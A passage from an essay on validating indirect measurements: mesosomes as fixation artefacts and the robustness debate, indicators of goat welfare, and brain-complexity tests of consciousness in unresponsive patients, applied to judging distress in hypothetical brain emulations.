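Neither argument works, because a membrane can fold up without the cell making more of it, and the size of an artefact can depend on the state the cell was in when the fixative reached it. For example, *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports many mesosome-like structures in *Bacillus subtilis* cells treated with a toxic compound and few in untreated cells, while accepting that fixatives produce such structures. Likewise, a distress score that rises with simulated injury could still be an artefact of how developers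 built the emulation.

The count for osmium-fixed cells also had a weakness. Higgins and Daneo-Moore analysed only clean fractures, in part because smeared ones rarely showed mesosomes. The 65% comes from their best samples, and in most of their osmium experiments the figure was 8 to 14%. They may have been right that the smeared fractures were bad, but they were judging the quality of a picture partly by whether it contained what they were looking for, which is the regress that Collins described among physicists.

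As late as 1975, Greenawalt and Whiteside's *Mesosomes* gave these "membranous bacterial organelles" a 59-page review. Opinion changed over the following years. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) froze bacteria so that their water set like glass instead of forming crystals. They sliced the frozen cells and looked at them directly, without fixing, staining or drying them. The knife did severe damage, but the damage was recognisable because it always lined up with the direction of the cut. They could make out details of about 3 nanometres, fine enough to show a cell membrane 5.5 nanometres thick. They concluded that mesosomes are artefacts, which appear in large numbers while osmium is fixing the cell.

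These slices also answered the argument about invisible mesosomes, because nothing in them depended on the path of a fracture. The argument had been reasonable, since real structures can be hard to see. In the same frozen slices, the region that holds a growing bacterium's DNA is hardly distinguishable from the rest of the cell. This didn't worry biologists because they knew about the DNA from genetics and chemistry, but they had no comparable evidence for mesosomes.

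### Counting methods and counting errors

The first four rows of the table combine two fixatives with two ways of looking, and the results all lie between 65 and 78%. Together they are much weaker evidence for mesosomes than results from four independent methods would be, because in every case a chemical fixative had acted on the cell before the microscopist did anything else, and it could have introduced the same error each time.

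It helps to write each method as a list of the steps that might create an artefact:

- Thin slices: fixative, drying, resin, knife, stain.
- Freeze-fracture of fixed cells: fixative, freezing, fracture, metal coating.

The fixative is the only preparation step that thin slicing and freeze-fracture shared. The two methods gave similar figures, and freeze-fracture uses neither resin nor a knife, so it is unlikely that either was producing the mesosomes. But the agreement was no evidence against the fixative. A hundred more laboratories cutting thin slices would have made the figures more precise without testing whether the fixative was responsible. In the language of diagnostic tests, the methods' errors were not conditionally independent.

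Nanninga identified the shared step by leaving it out and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This comparison was more informative than any number of further pictures of fixed cells, because real mesosomes and artefacts would have looked alike in them.

Listing the steps that two procedures share doesn't reveal every common source of error, though. Higgins and Daneo-Moore saw mesosomes in half of their chilled cells after adding glycerol, without any fixative. They took this as good evidence that mesosomes exist in unfixed cells, which was reasonable judging by the steps alone. It now seems likelier that glycerol and cold also disturb the membrane, and that it folds in much the same way whatever disturbs it. They themselves thought glycerol might alter the membrane's structure. So two procedures with no step in common can still produce the same error if both expose the same weakness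 in the specimen. To rule that out, researchers need to understand the specimen as well as their instruments.

Fixatives don't always produce false membranes. *Creation of artifactual internal membranes during fixation of Methanobacterium thermoautotrophicum* (1987) compares several fixation recipes on a methane-producing microbe. Three of them always produced internal membranes, and researchers had already speculated about what such membranes did for the microbe. Three others produced none, and neither did freezing. Glutaraldehyde at 2.5% produced membranes in a phosphate buffer but not in a cacodylate buffer. Anyone who had tried only the first three recipes would have found perfect agreement. Regnault's habit of varying one detail of an instrument's construction at a time would have exposed the problem if someone had thought to vary the buffer.

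### Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson

Philosophers call a result robust when several independent methods agree on it, which is what triangulation aims for. William Wimsatt made the best-known case for treating robustness as a mark of what is real. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Seeing Things* notes that philosophers have also used robustness to defend scientific realism against several kinds of sceptic.

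In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to test this idea and argued that the idea failed. For fifteen years microscopists had treated images from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, before deciding that mesosomes were artefacts. Rasmussen held that they had not used robustness to reach this decision and would not have been justified in using it. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that he had read too little of the research. On her reading, the more robust body of evidence came to count against mesosomes, and microscopists used robustness to decide the matter and were justified in doing so.

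Rasmussen is right about the 1960s if "robust" means that many preparations agree. But most of those preparations began with a fixative, so they did not meet the requirement of independent methods. His best evidence is the glycerol result, where the methods looked independent and the conclusion was still wrong. In 1974 a careful researcher who applied robustness to the available data could easily have sided with Higgins and Daneo-Moore.

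Culp is right about where the evidence ended up. Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells showed few or no mesosomes in two species, and the frozen slices, prepared differently, supported this. One could object that all these methods involve freezing, which might destroy mesosomes. Fixed cells keep their mesosomes when frozen, but that only partly answers the objection, because the fixative might have toughened them. The three harmless recipes for the methane-making microbe answer it better, because they involved no freezing and still showed no internal membranes. But those results come from a different organism, and they appeared in 1987, after most microscopists had made up their minds.

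Robert Hudson thinks both of them focus on the wrong thing. In *Seeing Things*, he examines five episodes from the history of science, including this one, and argues that scientists didn't really reason from robustness in any of them. In his view, they asked which procedure was reliable and believed what it showed. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson 2003) responds to Rasmussen's later complaint that the methods of mesosome research kept changing and so gave philosophers no consistent rule to learn from.

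The papers support Hudson's description quite well. Dubochet and colleagues argued that their procedure avoids the known sources of artefacts and that they could recognise the damage it does cause, rather than counting how many methods agreed. Nanninga also asked what one preparation step did to the cell. Higgins and Daneo-Moore made nearly the same comparison as Nanninga on a different species, which suggests that their methods were steadier than Rasmussen allows.

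But Hudson's account does not explain how anyone knew that the images of frozen cells were reliable. Higgins and Daneo-Moore accepted that freeze-fracture needs very little preparation, yet they still believed that it hid real structures. To answer them, researchers had to look at unfixed cells without fracturing them. Confidence in freezing therefore came partly from agreement between procedures that would have gone wrong in different ways, as Culp argues.

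### Fixed brains

A brain scan for an emulation normally begins with fixed tissue too, and fixatives also distort animal cells. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* gives examples. In sea-urchin eggs, glutaraldehyde produced large membrane bubbles where storage granules were starting to fuse with the cell's outer membrane. In a line of human cells, fixation shrank small compartments called endosomes. They were round in frozen cells and irregular in fixed ones, although the length of membrane around them was the same.

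Biologists have a great deal of evidence for neurons and synapses that doesn't involve electron microscopes, including electrical recordings from living animals, so the mesosome case gives little reason to doubt that these structures are real. A shared preparation could still mislead developers about finer details, such as the exact size of a synapse, from which they might estimate its strength, or whether a very thin fibre is continuous.

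Such an error could affect both sides of the circle. Suppose that fixation damages the thinnest fibres in a mouse's brain, and that some of these normally dampen pain signals. The scan misses them, so the emulation has too little damping and is in pain even when nothing has injured it. To check fidelity, the developers compare its wiring with that of a second mouse. The wiring matches because they fixed both brains in the same way. To detect distress, they measure how far activity in the pain pathway rises above the emulation's resting level, which they assume is normal because the emulation passed the fidelity check. The indicator therefore stays at zero while the emulation rests in pain. The developers conclude from the two checks that the emulation is faithful and comfortable, but the missing fibres have made both results wrong.

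A recording of resting activity in a living mouse would help where a third scanned mouse would not, because the living mouse has not been treated with fixative and its pain pathway would be much quieter than the emulation's. But developers would have to compare the two pathways before using the recording to adjust the emulation. Otherwise they might quieten the emulation's pathway by changing some other value, and not notice the missing fibres until a situation arose where they mattered.

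Developers could also repeat Nanninga's experiment on brain tissue by freezing one small sample from the pain pathway, fixing a neighbouring one and scanning both. They couldn't do this with a whole mouse brain, because ice crystals form in thick samples before the cold reaches the middle. If the two samples differed, developers would still have to work out which was closer to the living brain. Higgins and Daneo-Moore got the equivalent question about bacteria wrong, even with very good data.

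## Validating signs of welfare in goats

Microscopists settled the dispute over mesosomes by looking at bacteria that had not been chemically fixed, but animal welfare scientists have no comparable way to observe a goat's feelings. The philosopher Heather Browning calls feelings a "hidden" target of measurement. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, Browning (2023) explains that researchers also use indirect signs for things that are merely hard to measure, such as biodiversity. With enough time and money, though, they could survey the species in a few places and check whether an indicator follows the true count. They cannot check a goat's ear position against its feelings in the same way, because they cannot measure the feelings directly.

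An indicator is useful only if it is causally connected to its target. Browning distinguishes indicators by the direction of that connection. A causal indicator is a condition that changes welfare, such as food, disease or company. An effect indicator is a sign that welfare has changed, such as a stress hormone in the blood or an attempt to escape. For the emulated mouse, the inflamed paw is a causal indicator of pain and the grimace is an effect indicator.

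### Browning's four steps

Browning proposes a procedure for validating indicators without access to the target.

1. Researchers assume that one indicator is connected with welfare, and they choose an assumption that they have separate reasons to believe. Goats live in groups and call to each other in distress, so isolation is probably bad for them.
2. They use this assumption to test an indicator of the other type. If they have assumed that isolation is bad, they isolate some goats and look for a sign that changes.
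3. They test the same sign again under a different assumption, for example by changing the quality of the food instead of the company.
4. They use the signs and conditions that pass to test further ones.

The second step requires an indicator of the other type because two conditions can't validate each other. Good food and company might occur together on well-run farms even if one of them did nothing for the animals. Two signs can support each other, but someone has to change the animal's conditions to make the signs vary, and that requires an assumption about those conditions.

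After two steps, researchers know only that *if* isolation is bad for goats, a certain sign reveals it. Browning notes that welfare scientists often stop there. They expose animals to something presumably stressful and treat whatever changes as a sign of stress.

Her example of the fourth step comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who suggested in 2005 that researchers start with drugs that people say make them more joyful or sadder. Researchers could then give the same drugs to animals and see whether the animals play more or call differently. The method uses drugs rather as physicists used pulses of known energy to calibrate gravitational-wave detectors. It assumes that people report their feelings reliably enough and that a drug acts in the same way on brains with similar pathways.

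### Why step three is there

The third step rests on an argument by William Wimsatt, whose defence of robustness also figured in the dispute about mesosomes. He describes traditional scientific method as deriving many conclusions from a few axioms through long chains of reasoning. Each step has a small chance of error, and one error breaks the chain. If each step is 95% reliable, a chain of ten steps is only about 60% reliable (0.95¹⁰). Wimsatt therefore advised that "fallible thinkers should avoid long serial chains of thinking".

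Adding parallel, independent tests makes it less likely that all of them are wrong, whereas adding steps to a chain makes it weaker. If three tests each have a 20% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The calculation changes if the tests share an assumption. Suppose half of each test's 20% risk comes from one assumption that all three share. The chance that all three mislead is then just over 10%, and adding more similar tests will never bring it below 10%. Browning accepts that tests always share some assumptions, and requires only that none of the shared ones be problematic or unconfirmed.

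### Four situations at a goat sanctuary

Browning applies her steps to an experiment reported in *Emotions in goats* (Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott, 2015). The experiment involved 22 adult goats at a sanctuary in Kent, according to *The Secret Lives of Goats* (2019), a blog post by The Neurocritic that quotes the methods. The goats had lived there for at least two years and were used to people. Each went through four situations. The table includes the heart-rate levels from *Goat cognition and emotions*, a 2022 talk in which Mandel-Briefer reviewed the work.

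| Situation | What happened | Assumed feeling | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The goat stood in a pen with hay, next to another goat | Neutral | Low |
| Anticipation | It waited for a treat it had learned to expect | Good | High |
| Frustration | The goat in the next pen got food and it did not | Bad | High |
| Isolation | It stood alone behind a hedge | Bad | Low |

Emotions vary in arousal, which is how activated the body is, and in valence, which is whether the feeling is good or bad. An anxious animal and an excited one are both highly aroused, but their feelings have opposite valence. Briefer and colleagues used heart rate to establish how arousing each situation was, then checked which other measures changed with arousal and which changed with the valence they had assumed.

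Most of the measures changed with arousal. In the more arousing situations the goats breathed faster, and the intervals between their heartbeats varied less. They moved about more, jerked their heads more, pointed their ears forwards more and sideways less, and called more often and at a higher pitch. Only three changed with valence. In the good situation the goats pointed their ears backwards less often, kept their tails up for longer and called at a steadier pitch than in the bad ones.

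On Browning's reading, the experiment started from two separate assumptions, one about food and one about company. She thinks this makes it much less likely that the signs respond to something other than welfare, because welfare is the most likely link between food and company.

### Two assumptions or one

Arousal is another possible link. Suppose researchers withhold food from goats one day and companions the next, and the goats bleat more both times. Bleating would seem to have passed the third step as a sign of poor welfare, even if the goats bleat only because both losses agitate them. In that case, they would bleat just as much while waiting for a treat. The researchers would have mistaken arousal for poor welfare both times, despite relying on two different assumptions about welfare.

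Call rate behaved like this in the Kent experiment, and so did heart rate, which was high whether goats expected food or watched a neighbour eat it. Browning elsewhere gives heart rate as an example of a validated sign, used to compare sheep handled by people with sheep handled by machines. Heart rate might show that the handling made a difference to the sheep, but not which kind they preferred. Even AWRN's *Emotions in goats* (2016), a summary of the goat experiment for welfare researchers, lists forward-pointing ears as a sign of a positive state, although the experiment linked them to arousal.

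Browning can reply that her independence requirement already rules this out. Two tests that both assumed the effects of food and company were not due to arousal would not be independent, because nobody had confirmed that assumption. Whether the goat experiment meets the requirement depends on which shared assumption is in question.

The design rules out arousal quite well as an explanation. Anticipation and frustration both raised the heart rate, so a difference between them probably has another cause. Arousal was high in frustration and low in isolation, the two bad situations, so a sign that they share is unlikely to reflect arousal either. This evidence depends on how well heart rate measures arousal, and a goat's heart also beats faster when it walks around. Still, measuring arousal was much better than guessing it. *Vocal encoding of heritable sociability prevails over emotions in sheep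 bleats* describes isolation as fairly arousing for lambs on the grounds that sheep are gregarious, and the same reasoning would have given the wrong answer for these goats.

The experiment's only good situation was waiting for a treat, and it tested company only by taking it away. All three signs of good feeling could therefore be signs of expecting food. Even if they do reflect feeling, a contented goat lying beside a companion might show neither the raised tail nor the steady pitch, which Mandel-Briefer links to excitement. The order of the tests may also have mattered, since each goat went through frustration after anticipation, according to the methods quoted by The Neurocritic. Browning is right that the experiment rested on two assumptions about what is bad for goats, but it rested on only one about what is good for them. A calm, pleasant situation without food would have been a useful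 addition.

### When a sign fails a repeat test

A later experiment at the same sanctuary shows how hard it is to interpret a failure. Baciadonna, Briefer and McElligott, in *Investigation of reward quality-related behaviour as a tool to assess emotions*, divided 30 goats into three groups. Every goat heard a whistle and two clicks, then waited. The wait grew from 20 seconds to five minutes over 11 test days. After it, one group got apple and carrot, one got the same food in a transparent box that let them smell the food but that they could not open, and one got nothing. The table shows what the goats did during the wait. The first two rows come from the longest delay, and the third is an average over the experiment.

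| | Treat | Unreachable food | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears forward (seconds per minute) | 34.5 | 14.9 | 7.9 |
| Calls per minute | 2.42 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ears back (seconds per minute) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Ears pointing back had been considered a sign of bad feeling, but the goats that were shown unreachable food pointed their ears back least, significantly less than the goats that got nothing. Steadiness of pitch didn't differ between the groups, but this was a weak test because the unreachable-food group supplied only 13 usable calls, and two goats made 84 of the 103 calls in the treat group.

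One possible explanation is that ears pointing back are a sign of uncertainty. Foxes also point their ears back when waiting for an unpredictable treat, and the goats that heard clicks followed by nothing may have been unsure what to expect. Another is that the goats didn't much mind the box. Their heart rate, activity and calls were no different from those of goats that got nothing. In that case, the assumption that they would mind it was wrong, and the sign may still be valid.

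Baciadonna and colleagues conclude that researchers must check whether a situation designed to change an animal's emotions actually changes them. But to check that, researchers need a sign of emotion they already trust, so they face the same circularity as developers of a brain emulation.

Other goat experiments also leave it unclear whether the assumption or the sign is wrong. In a judgement bias test, animals learn that one place holds food and another does not, and then face a place in between. Researchers interpret readiness to approach it as optimism, and optimism as a sign of good mood. Grooming should be pleasant, but Baciadonna et al. (2016), in *Judgement bias in goats (Capra hircus)*, found that it did not make goats more optimistic. Mandel-Briefer also reports a comparison of nine goats rescued from poor conditions more than two years earlier with nine that had no such history.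 The rescued females were more optimistic. They may have recovered remarkably well, or optimism in this test may have little to do with mood.

Goats might be better judges of what a call means. In *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations*, Baciadonna, Briefer and colleagues (2019) played goats nine calls from either good or bad situations, followed by three of the opposite valence. They expected the goats to look towards the loudspeaker more when the valence changed, but the goats tended to look less after the first changed call and more after the second. Baciadonna and colleagues interpreted the initial drop as freezing and concluded that goats can probably tell the calls apart. This evidence is modest because they had not predicted the drop. Even a goat that can tell the calls apart may have learned only that the caller was expecting food.

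### Welfare with and without consciousness

These experiments don't show whether the goats felt anything. For this reason the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who helped make feelings central to welfare science in the 1980s, now wants to define welfare without them. On her definition, an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and "has what it wants", and researchers can find out what it wants by offering it choices. She gives the example of a bird that keeps flying into the bars of its cage. Its welfare is obviously poor, though it may not consciously feel anything.

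In *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, Birch (2022) thinks that Marian Dawkins's best argument comes from experiments on people. When researchers show people an angry face too briefly to be seen consciously, some still start to sweat. Some people who cannot consciously see a face because of damage to the visual cortex can still guess better than chance whether it is happy or angry. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues infer that one brain pathway produces defensive reactions without any feeling, while feelings depend on another.

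Birch doesn't find this evidence overwhelming. People might see the face unconsciously and still consciously feel the fear it causes, and some patients with this kind of blindness could report a feeling. But he points out that the two-pathway view makes validation harder even if it is only credible, because a goat might then put its ears back without feeling anything. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell conscious from unconscious emotion in animals, so a definition of welfare that requires consciousness makes every indicator harder to validate.

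This is a problem for Browning's third step in particular. Food, company and Panksepp's drugs might all change a state that the animal doesn't feel. Every test then depends on assuming that the state is felt, and independent tests are not supposed to share an unconfirmed assumption of this kind. More causes and more signs would help to show that goats have states that are good or bad for them in Dawkins's sense, but would do much less to show that these states are conscious.

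Birch nevertheless rejects Dawkins's definition because it leaves out what makes welfare matter morally. A paramecium, a single cell with no nervous system, backs away from strong salt solution. It can be healthy or unhealthy, and it has states that drive it to escape, but ignoring those states is at most a trivial wrong. Governments rely on welfare scientists for advice on questions such as whether to ban boiling lobsters alive, and the answer depends largely on whether lobsters suffer. Birch considers dividing the concept into "functional welfare" and "experienced welfare", as philosophers have divided consciousness, but recommends against it.

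The case for the division is stronger for emulations. An emulated mouse that learns to avoid simulated shocks has functional welfare whether or not it feels anything, and developers could probably validate signs of functional welfare. Separate terms would make it harder to present those signs as evidence of suffering, or their absence as evidence of comfort. But developers might study functional welfare because it is easier, and never study experience.

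### The four steps in an emulation

Developers could carry out the second step far better than anyone can with goats. They could put an emulated mouse in exactly the same state before every run, then give or withhold a treat. To control for arousal, they could hold the simulated heart rate and the brain's arousal signals at one level and vary only the treat. They could also silence the circuits they believe carry pleasure. If the supposed sign of pleasure still appeared, something else must be producing it. However, a brain with its arousal held fixed is in a state that no living mouse is ever in, so signs that work there may not work in ordinary runs.

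The first step is weakened most when applied to an emulation. The assumption that isolation is bad for goats is plausible because it fits how they evolved and how their bodies respond to stress, and because hardly anyone doubts that goats have feelings. Evolution and physiology support the same assumption about an emulation only to the extent that the copy is faithful, and the general confidence that goats can feel does not carry over at all. Controlling the cause more precisely does not solve this problem, because a simulated injury would change the facial expression just as reliably in a program that felt nothing.

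The third step is still partly useful. A mistake in the simulated stomach would distort a test that uses food but not one that uses company, so a sign that passed both would be more trustworthy. But both tests would run on the same program, so developers would again need emulations from separate teams. Even then, the results would all depend on the assumption that such programs can feel.

The fourth step would become the kind of chain that Wimsatt warned against. Suppose developers start from Panksepp's drugs to validate an emulated mouse's grimace as a sign of pain. They have to assume that people accurately report what a painkiller does, that it does the same for a living mouse, that the mouse's grimace changes with its pain, and that the emulation's grimace is connected to pain in the same way. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that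 all four are true is about 66%. Further experiments on people and mice could make the first three nearly certain, but if developers gave the fourth only a 50% chance, the chance that all four are true could not exceed 50%.

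## Detecting awareness in patients who cannot respond

Unlike goats that have been isolated, people can usually tell researchers afterwards how an experience felt. Researchers can therefore look for a sign of consciousness in people who report their experiences, then check for it in people who can't.

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes, sleep and wake, but never respond to anything around them. Doctors call this a vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness. Patients in a minimally conscious state sometimes follow an object with their eyes or obey a simple instruction. Locked-in patients are aware but almost completely paralysed, so a doctor who judges by behaviour alone may think they are unconscious.

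A test for consciousness detects whether a patient experiences anything, not whether the experience is bad. Such a test matters for emulations because every distress indicator for an emulated mouse relies on the assumption that the program can feel, and the test is an attempt to check that assumption.

### The response to a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index measures how complicated a brain's response to a disturbance is. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. One of them, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, had proposed that a brain is conscious only if its parts both affect one another and behave differently from one another. Researchers calculate the index in four steps.

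1. They hold a coil against the head and deliver a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record what follows. They repeat this many times and average the recordings.
2. From the average, a program estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred. It makes a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds or so. It enters 1 where activity clearly exceeded the level before the pulse, and 0 elsewhere.
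3. The program compresses the grid by the Lempel-Ziv method, which splits a string into pieces that mostly copy earlier parts of it. The string 0101010101010101 needs only three pieces, because everything after the first 0 and 1 is a copy. The equally long 0001101001000101 needs six.
4. It divides the number of pieces by the number expected for a random grid with the same share of ones.

As a formula,

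PCI = c log₂L / (LH)

where c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p the share of ones.

The index is low if the pulse affects only the area near the coil, because the 1s then form a compact block that is easy to describe. It is also low if the pulse sets off the same wave everywhere, because the rows then repeat. It is high only if the response spreads and differs from place to place.

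Casali and colleagues measured 32 healthy people and 20 patients.

| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in dreamless sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, under one of three anaesthetics | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative | 0.19–0.31 |

The waking and unconscious ranges were far apart in healthy people, but in patients the lowest minimally conscious value was only 0.01 above the highest vegetative one.

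### Setting the cut-off

In *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity* (2016), Silvia Casarotto and colleagues looked for a reliable cut-off between consciousness and unconsciousness on an index of brain complexity. They first tested 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake during the measurement and could answer at once. Others were asleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine and described dreams when they woke. The rest woke from sleep or other anaesthetics with nothing to report. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error.

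Including dreamers is the best part of this design. They were as unresponsive as people in dreamless sleep but had a high index, so the index was not merely measuring whether someone could respond. Dreamers also resemble the patients more closely than awake people do, which gives the cut-off something like the shared range that helped to extend temperature scales.

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to patients who could not report anything. The index exceeded it in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 vegetative ones. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong about them.

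Chance errors are unlikely to explain all nine. If 60 of the 150 people were unconscious, finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would produce about two false alarms among 43 patients. But an injured brain might respond to the pulse in a complicated way for reasons that don't arise in a healthy sleeper, and testing the 150 people could not have revealed this unless some of them were unconscious and had similar injuries.

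The cut-off also relies on memory, because someone who forgot a dream would report nothing. If Casarotto and colleagues counted some forgotten dreams as unconsciousness, the cut-off may be so high that the test misses some patients with faint experiences.

Later work has broadly supported the index. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports an independent test on 24 patients. The index was above the cut-off in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. The researchers wrote that these four high values "might suggest a covert capacity for consciousness". Others already use the index to follow treatment. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* uses it to assess patients' level of consciousness, based on the 2013 ranges.

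Doctors can also ask an unresponsive patient to imagine an action, such as playing tennis, and look for the matching brain activity. Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024) that they found this activity in 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. But they found it in only 43 of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. The magnetic pulse test doesn't require patients to hear, understand or cooperate, so the two methods make rather different mistakes.

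Doctors still have no gold standard for detecting consciousness in these patients. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an updated review by an international expert group, notes that when injury cuts a patient off from both sensation and movement, researchers can only infer consciousness from the brain's internal physiology. In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) writes that even in humans it is often unclear whether a marker tracks consciousness itself, something consciousness requires, or something it produces. A patient might have the brain organisation that consciousness requires but be unconscious because another requirement is missing.

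### Errors in reports

Researchers chose the cut-off to match what people reported, so its credibility depends on those reports, however advanced the equipment. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that nobody can identify errors in such reports. If introspection is the only way to investigate experience, there is nothing to check it against, so even an extreme bias would go unnoticed.

Matthias Michel disagrees, and in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* he distinguishes two ways of checking a detection method. In concordance-calibration, researchers compare the method with another that rests on different assumptions. In model-calibration, they predict how the method would behave if it were accurate and if it had a particular fault, then see which prediction matches its actual behavior.

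For concordance-calibration, Michel compares whether people say they saw something with how well they perform. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen, and the participant says whether it was a square or a diamond and then whether she saw it or guessed. Her accuracy is some evidence of consciousness because the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. Her report is also some evidence because people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, though neither principle always holds.

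In blindsight, people with a damaged visual cortex guess well about things they say they can't see. Michel takes this as a case where performance is misleading about awareness. He concludes that a report-based method is better than performance alone if it agrees with performance in ordinary cases and handles blindsight correctly. He compares this to how people came to trust thermoscopes over their hands to judge temperature.

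Irvine and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that model-calibration could work, because introspection depends on too many factors. Schwitzgebel calls introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Michel replies that researchers need to model only the systematic errors, since random ones, such as pressing the wrong button, mostly cancel out over many trials.

His example is an experiment by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan (2010). Participants judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. A high bet should indicate that they saw the letters clearly. But people who hate losing money might bet low even when they saw something.

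A simplified calculation shows how large this error could be. Let p be the participant's confidence that she is right. If gains and losses matter equally to her, the high bet is better whenever p is above 1/2. If losses matter twice as much as equal gains, the high bet is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) to her and the low bet is worth 0.5p − (1 − p), so the high bet is better only when p is above 2/3. Someone who is 60% sure would then bet low, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that she had seen nothing.

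Fleming and Dolan simulated participants with and without this aversion to loss. Real participants behaved like the simulated loss-averse ones, and other researchers then designed bets in which nobody could lose money. This was a success, but it addressed one fault that was already known. Developers could likewise simulate how a badly placed virtual camera would affect a grimace score, but not the effects of a fault they hadn't thought of.

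### Moving outward from agreed cases

McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks his argument leaves two worries unanswered. One is that we know only through introspection that good performance goes with consciousness, so it is unclear how such performance could be grounds for rejecting an introspective report. The thermoscope example doesn't settle this, because the two hands in the lukewarm water already gave conflicting sensations, whereas people with blindsight consistently say that they see nothing.

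The other worry is that choosing between report and performance may be arbitrary. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and we know nothing else, we should believe neither. Michel sides with blindsight patients' reports, whereas the philosopher Ian Phillips thinks the patients have poor but conscious vision and are reluctant to say they see anything.

McKilliam's solution is to look for a natural kind, a group of features that occur together because a common mechanism produces them. Researchers start from reports, find abilities and bodily reactions that go with them, and ask what mechanism would best explain the pattern. They can then look for the mechanism in cases where the evidence conflicts.

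He applies this to mental images. When people see green lines with one eye and red lines with the other, their experience alternates between the two. Imagining green beforehand makes them more likely to see green first. People with vivid mental images also sweat more when they read a frightening story, and their pupils respond to the brightness of an imagined object. People who say they have no mental images show little or no sign of these effects, although frightening pictures affect them normally. If someone claimed vivid images but showed none of these effects, and the experiments were sound, the best explanation might be that she was mistaken about her own experience.

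The opposite case, in which someone denies having images but shows all their effects, is harder because she could be wrong or her images could be unconscious. McKilliam would then look for evidence of a separate group of people who have only unconscious images. The existing evidence is also less consistent than the main findings suggest. In one study, people with weak imagery took longer to mentally rotate a shape the further they had to turn it, as other people do.

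Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of this strategy for testing consciousness in general. As Koch describes it, researchers validate tests on cases everyone agrees about, then move to neighbouring groups and gradually to stranger ones. They revise their confidence in each test depending on whether its results agree with those of the others. This combines epistemic iteration with triangulation and doesn't require a perfect test at the start.

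*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (McKilliam, 2025) gives an example of how the strategy might be applied to fish. Consciousness seems to help people override a response prompted by a hint and quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish can do both, and if showing them a second image straight after the first disrupts these abilities as it does in humans, that would be good evidence that fish process information in the way that goes with experience in people.

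But McKilliam raises a serious problem. Thermometers improved because there was a single thing, temperature, for them to measure. There may be several overlapping clusters of features near what people call consciousness, such as making information available to the whole brain, monitoring oneself and processing sensations. If so, repeated correction might lead researchers with different starting points to measure different things.

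Newton's method for finding square roots, which Chang uses as a model for iteration, illustrates this. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to about 1.4142, but a first guess of −1 leads to about −1.4142. Both sequences converge, and both answers give 2 when squared, so neither convergence nor squaring the answer would show which root someone had wanted.

Researchers who start by trusting reports might settle on the brain processes that make information widely available, while those who start by trusting performance might settle on sensory processing. If a mouse emulation had a working early pain pathway but no working links from it to the rest of the brain, the two groups might disagree about whether the pathway's activity was suffering, even if both had revised their indicators carefully. McKilliam thinks researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting from reports,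 but he admits this is speculative.

### When brain measures inherit the bias of reports

Replacing reports with brain recordings doesn't remove the problem if researchers use reports to sort the recordings. In many studies, researchers show people faint images, divide the trials into "seen" and "unseen", and treat brain activity in the unseen trials as unconscious. The sorting depends on each participant's criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before saying she saw something.

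Imagine eight trials in which an image produces signals of strength 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 in the brain.

| | Trials called seen | Average signal, seen | Average signal, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict participant | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Lenient participant | 3 to 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The brain activity is identical, but the strict participant's recordings appear to contain more of both conscious and unconscious processing. One might have expected strictness to raise one and lower the other.

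Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*. Sixteen people watched patterns of lines, some of which contained a square for 40 milliseconds. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money when they missed a square, and in others when they reported a square that wasn't there. A second experiment with 26 people used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, a widely used four-step scale from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Fahrenfort and colleagues told these participants to keep answering according to what they experienced.

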